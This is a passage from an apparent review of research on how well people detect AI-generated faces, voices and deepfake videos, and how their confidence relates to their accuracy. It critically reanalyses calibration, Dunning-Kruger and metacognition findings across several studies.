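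If everyone had used 0% for a guess and 100% for complete certainty, a rating of 63.7% would correspond to a probability of about 82%. Overprecision would then be 19 points, nearly the same as the 20-point gap in 2021. If everyone had meant a probability, overprecision would be the published 1.2 points. Participants probably differed in how they read the question, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 19 points. Because the 2021 scale tends to exaggerate overconfidence and the later one can hide it, the two studies may not conflict on certainty.

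### Other measurements for video

Other recent studies do not settle the matter. Hashmi and colleagues found that confidence exceeded accuracy for both of their sets of videos, but participants gave only one confidence rating per set, after judging it twice. Xue and colleagues cite *Beyond the Naked Eye*, a 2026 experiment by Fatima, Wu and Uzun on manipulated videos, in which 22.4% of participants were overconfident and 27.6% underconfident, so neither error clearly dominated.

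*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* reports an expected calibration error of 0.24 for real videos and 0.32 for deepfakes among 195 adults aged 21 to 40. To calculate this measure, researchers group judgments by stated confidence, find the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. Participants were equally confident about both kinds of video but less accurate on deepfakes (72%, compared with 79% on real videos), which helps explain the difference.

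The measure counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so these figures do not show that people were overconfident. They may not even show poor calibration. Each participant judged only two real videos and two deepfakes, so their accuracy on each type could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone who is 75% sure of both answers, and has a 75% chance of being right on each, will have an average error of about 0.28. Perfectly calibrated people could therefore produce results much like the published ones.

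### Whether the worst performers overestimate most

Köbis and colleagues also report that people with low scores were the most overconfident, based on a correlation of −0.475 between participants' scores and their overconfidence. They call this the Dunning-Kruger effect, after the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argued that people who lack a skill also tend to be unable to tell that they lack it.

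Much of this correlation follows from how Köbis and colleagues calculated overconfidence, as the number of answers people believed they got right minus the number they did get right. For any given belief, a higher score therefore automatically means lower overconfidence. Suppose two people score 7 and two score 11, and in each pair one person believes they got 8 and the other 12. Belief is then unrelated to score. But the low scorers overestimate themselves by 1 and 5, or 3 on average, while the high scorers' errors are −3 and +1, or −1 on average. The correlation between overconfidence and score is −0.71, although the low scorers are no worse at judging themselves.

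In general, if belief and score are unrelated, the expected correlation is

r = −SD(score) / √[SD(score)² + SD(belief)²]

where SD is the standard deviation. In the 2021 experiment, the standard deviation was 1.86 videos for scores and, working back from the published figures, about 3.2 for beliefs. This gives r = −0.50, slightly stronger than the correlation that Köbis and colleagues found. The correlation between belief and score themselves works out at only about 0.04. Participants' estimates therefore contained almost no information about whether they had done better or worse than others.

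Köbis and colleagues concede that the pattern is often "partially mechanical", because worse performers have more room to be overconfident. Someone with all 16 answers correct can't overestimate their score, while someone with 5 correct can overestimate it by up to 11. The researchers still conclude that low performers in particular are overconfident. This describes the data accurately, but it doesn't show that low performers had less insight than anyone else.

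Participants also had few real differences in ability to be aware of. If all of them had been equally able and equally inclined to answer "fake", chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 1.8 videos, nearly the observed 1.86, so many of the low scorers may have been unlucky.

Xue and colleagues found the same pattern when they divided participants into four groups by score. The table shows the lowest and highest groups.

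| | Lowest scorers (247 people) | Highest scorers (192 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 44.9% | 81.9% |
| Expected accuracy | 58.8% | 64.4% |
| Mean certainty | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| Actual percentile | 13 | 90 |
| Estimated percentile | 59 | 67 |

The lowest group scored below the average for random guessing, so part of their result must be due to bad luck, which nobody could have predicted before the task. The highest group presumably had some good luck. Still, people had little idea of their relative ability. The two groups differed by 37 points in actual accuracy but by less than six in expected accuracy. Across all participants, the published standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.13 between expected and actual accuracy.

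The average overestimate was almost zero because low scorers overestimated their accuracy, high scorers underestimated theirs, and these errors cancelled out. The average therefore does not mean that individuals judged themselves well.

### Who is overconfident, and what they share

In Xue and colleagues' study, older people, frequent users of generative AI and people who rated their own AI literacy highly were more overconfident on all three measures. Older participants were less accurate but did not rate themselves correspondingly lower. Frequent users and people with high self-rated literacy were more accurate than others, but their self-assessments were higher by an even larger margin. The link with literacy is partly circular, because the literacy questionnaire asked people whether they could tell when they were dealing with AI. Someone who overrates this ability will report both high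 literacy and high expected accuracy.

Xue and colleagues also asked participants how likely they would be to share each clip with family or friends, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the analysis included all three forms of overconfidence, only overprecision was consistently associated with sharing. Participants whose overprecision was one standard deviation higher had an average willingness to share that was 0.33 points higher, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and use of AI.

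Greater overprecision went with more willingness to share clips that participants judged to be real, and less willingness to share those they judged to be AI-generated. This may be because people are happier to pass on a video when they feel sure it is real. The study cannot establish that excessive certainty causes sharing, because participants reported their certainty about a clip and their willingness to share it within moments of each other. Some people may also choose high numbers on any scale, which would link certainty and willingness to share across individuals even if neither affected the other.

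## Whether people are less sure when they are wrong

Someone who overestimates their accuracy on average may still have useful doubts about particular answers. Metacognitive sensitivity is the degree to which a person is more confident when right than when wrong. It matters because people can act on doubt, for example by checking where a video came from before they share it.

Metacognitive sensitivity is separate from calibration. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge ten videos and get six right. Anna is 90% sure of each correct answer and 70% sure of each wrong one. Her confidence averages 82%, so she is overconfident by 22 percentage points, but she is always less sure when she is wrong. Ben is 60% sure of every answer, so he is perfectly calibrated, but his confidence can't be used to tell which four answers are wrong.

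A common measure is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. To draw the curve, researchers plot, for each confidence level, the share of correct answers at or above that level against the share of wrong answers at or above it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain the area as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, Anna's AUROC is 1 and Ben's is 0.5, which means no insight. A value below 0.5 means that a person tends to be surer when wrong.

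A low AUROC can result from a hard task as well as from poor self-knowledge, because people who are purely guessing have nothing to base their doubts on.

### Confidence in missed fakes

Köbis and colleagues report in their supplement how confident participants were in each kind of answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their published rates.

| Answer | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence | Share right |
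|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Authentic" | 79.8% | 79.2% | 79.5% | 55.7% |
| "Fake" | 75.7% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 61.8% |

Participants were about five points less sure when they wrongly called a video fake than when they correctly called one fake. They were only about half a point less sure when they accepted a fake as authentic than when they accepted a real video (95% interval roughly −0.3 to 1.4 points). Their confidence was therefore almost no help in identifying accepted fakes, which were the most common error and the one that matters most.

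Participants were also more confident in their "authentic" answers than in their "fake" ones, although the "authentic" answers were correct less often. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 20 points in the experiment, and the "authentic" answers account for about 16 of those points.

The likely reason is that a viewer who sees no flaw has the same experience whether the clip is real or a well-made fake. About 86% of the missed fakes came from the twelve harder clips. Viewers probably answered "fake" for more varied reasons. Some had noticed a real flaw, while others had only a vague suspicion, and the first group would plausibly be both surer and more often right.

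Participants had doubts, but these were poor predictors of their errors. Confidence was four points lower for each extra viewing of a clip, which suggests that people replayed clips when they were unsure. Yet participants who replayed clips more were not reliably more or less accurate.

### Faces and voices

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*. They asked 172 adults aged 18 to 30 to judge 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them real. The generated faces came from Adobe Firefly, and the generated voices were clones of real speakers made with an ElevenLabs tool. Participants saw each face for 2.75 seconds and heard each voice once, then said whether it was real and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Before each task, they studied a few labelled examples and practised with feedback.

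| | Faces | Voices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.5% | 54.0% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Confidence when right | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Confidence when wrong | 3.51 | 3.74 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.48 |

For faces, participants were somewhat less confident when they were wrong. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one would carry more confidence about 59% of the time, which is an AUROC of about 0.59. This is modest, but the task did not allow a much higher figure. With a d′ of 0.85, signal detection theory predicts an AUROC of about 0.64 for someone who favours neither answer and whose confidence perfectly reflects the strength of their impressions. For the voices, with a d′ of 0.20, it predicts only about 0.53.

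For voices, mean confidence was slightly higher on correct answers, a statistically significant difference, but the AUROC was significantly below 0.5, which implies that people tended to be surer when wrong. Both can be true because the AUROC depends only on which of two ratings is higher, while the difference in means also depends on how much higher it is. For example, people might usually have been a little surer of their wrong answers but occasionally much less sure of them.

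That would be odd, however, because the difference in means would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.53 if the ratings roughly followed bell curves. A five-point scale also produces many ties, and a calculation that gave them too little weight would lower the AUROC. Ivory and colleagues interpret the AUROC as worse-than-chance insight but do not reconcile it with the difference in means. It is safer to conclude that confidence was almost unrelated to whether a judgment of a voice was right.

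Participants also failed to notice that the voices were harder. Their average confidence was 3.79 for voices and 3.74 for faces, although they were more than 11 percentage points less accurate on voices. People who were confident about faces were usually confident about voices too. Average confidence on one task explained 66% of the variation in average confidence on the other, while d′ on one task explained only 2% of the variation in d′ on the other. Confidence therefore seems to reflect a person's general tendency to feel sure more than their skill at a particular task.

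The contrast between 66% and 2% probably exaggerates this. With 20 real and 20 cloned voices per person, chance alone would give d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, close to the observed 0.45. The experiment therefore measured differences in people's skill at telling real voices from cloned ones too imprecisely to show a strong link with anything. Average confidence over 40 ratings is much less affected by chance.

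The findings may not apply to all fake speech. The same listeners recognised only 51% of the voice clones, whereas the 529 listeners in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) detected 73% of speech deepfakes in English and Mandarin. Fakes with more clues could also give people better grounds for doubt.

### When the cues point the wrong way

Results were worse in an earlier study of faces, *AI Hyperrealism* (2023). Miller, Steward and colleagues showed 124 White Americans 100 White faces each, half of them made by StyleGAN2, an image generator from 2020. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human, but only 51.1% of the real ones. Their average d′ was −0.49, which means they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent but got them the wrong way round. Miller and colleagues call this AI hyperrealism.

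A second experiment helps explain this result. Another 610 people rated the faces on qualities such as symmetry and attractiveness, without knowing that any were artificial. They rated the AI faces as more average, familiar and well proportioned than the real ones, and less memorable. People in the first experiment had apparently taken familiar, well-proportioned faces to be human. A machine-learning model using the same ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, so the faces contained useful visible cues, but people misread them.

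Miller and colleagues also report that the people who made the most errors were the most confident, but this is true only for the AI faces. The correlation between a person's errors and their confidence was 0.39 for AI faces and −0.24 for human faces, so more confident people tended to make fewer errors on human faces.

Both correlations could arise because some people answered "human" more readily than others. Someone who often gives that answer will make many errors on AI faces and few on human ones. If such people also tend to be more confident, the two correlations will have opposite signs, even if confident people are no worse at the task overall. These correlations compare different people, not one person's right and wrong answers, as does the correlation of 0.379 between confidence and accuracy in the portrait study by Kim and colleagues.

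Miller and colleagues used meta-d′ to compare each person's confidence in right and wrong answers. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce a person's pattern of confidence if their confidence perfectly reflected the strength of their impressions. It was negative for 59% of participants, which means they were generally more confident when they were wrong.

That result largely follows from hyperrealism. Someone who takes a cue to mean the opposite of what it does will be most confident when the cue is strongest, which is also when they are most likely to be wrong. The published figures fit this explanation. About seven in ten participants with a positive d′ also had a positive meta-d′, compared with about three in ten of those with a negative d′. Confidence in the second group may have matched participants' impressions quite well, even though those impressions were misleading.

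The same explanation fits *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* less easily. Its 280 participants also judged StyleGAN2 faces, but they were right 62% of the time, and their confidence was still high and unrelated to accuracy. They were about equally confident about all the images, although accuracy on individual images ranged from 30% to 85%. Convincing fakes explain some of this, since they should produce confident mistakes. But if participants' confidence had followed their impressions, people who were right 62% of the time should have been somewhat surer of their correct answers.

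### Whether newer generators produce hyperrealism

Ivory and colleagues found no hyperrealism, and neither did most other studies of newer generators, as the table shows. The figures for the StyleGAN2 study with 62% accuracy come from its control group, which received no advice or training.

| Study | Generator | Real faces called real | AI faces called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | StyleGAN2, screened for flaws | 51.1% | 65.9% |
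| *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* | StyleGAN2, unscreened | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Adobe Firefly | 73.6% | 42.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85.7% | 15.3% |

The two StyleGAN2 studies differ partly because Miller and colleagues used images without obvious flaws. The race of the faces also matters. When Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment with screened images, they found hyperrealism for White faces but not for others. They attribute this to the generator's training photographs, about 69% of which showed White people.

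Race alone cannot explain why hyperrealism does not appear in newer studies. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) used only White faces, and its AI faces came from the website Generated Photos. The 54 participants correctly identified about 65% of both the AI and the real faces and showed no bias toward either answer. They saw only the inner part of each face, in greyscale, so hair and background could not have helped them spot the fakes.

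Images from newer generators can be easier to detect. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on images from five generators. Before participants received any training, their accuracy on single images was about 57% for StyleGAN2, 65% for its successor StyleGAN3, between 75% and 82% for images made through GPT-5, and nearly 90% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that the newer systems make faces look overly polished, which untrained people notice, whereas StyleGAN's flaws are small and local.

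Hyperrealism has not disappeared, though. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found it with StyleGAN3, where people of ordinary ability had a d′ of about −0.5. The choice of images may explain why Guo and colleagues got a different result for the same generator. Gray and colleagues excluded faces with glasses or hats, and Guo and colleagues found that more than half of StyleGAN3 faces with glasses had mismatched left and right sides. In a study described in the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why*, 126 adults rated AI faces as more real than photographs, and the effect was stronger in older adults. The announcement does not name the generator, so it is weak evidence about newer systems.

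These studies provide less evidence about confidence than about accuracy. Sulimani and colleagues asked for one confidence rating after all the faces and found that it was unrelated to accuracy. (They report a correlation of −0.46, probably a misprint for −0.046, which fits their p-value of 0.740.) Guo and colleagues asked once per session. Five months after training on a specific generator, participants' confidence had fallen from 3.67 to 3.41 out of 5, but their accuracy had not significantly declined. A single overall rating can show that confidence and accuracy change separately, but not whether people are less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

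### Super-recognizers

People with exceptional face recognition, known as super-recognizers, may be better at judging when they are wrong. Ivory and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dunn and colleagues in which people with above-average face recognition were more confident in correct judgments of synthetic faces than in wrong ones. Gray and colleagues report that super-recognizers in this research detected StyleGAN2 faces better than chance and that their confidence correlated with their accuracy. But Ivory and colleagues found that ordinary young adults were also more confident when they judged faces correctly.

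Exceptional face recognition does not guarantee good detection either. On StyleGAN3 faces, Gray and colleagues' super-recognizers had a d′ of 0.02, no better than guessing, though they avoided the hyperrealism that misled everyone else. A separate group of super-recognizers, who had about five minutes of training with examples of flaws and feedback on ten faces, had a much higher d′ of 0.74. Gray and colleagues also cite a study of deepfake videos in which super-recognizers did no better than other people, so any advantage they have may not extend beyond still images.

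Super-recognizers' confidence can be a problem in other tasks. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared them with forensic examiners, whose job is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Both groups were highly accurate. The super-recognizers decided quickly and with high confidence, and leaned toward answering "same person". The examiners worked slowly, favoured neither answer and moderated their confidence. Matching photographs differs from spotting fakes, but the comparison suggests that cautious confidence may depend on professional practice as well as on skill with faces.
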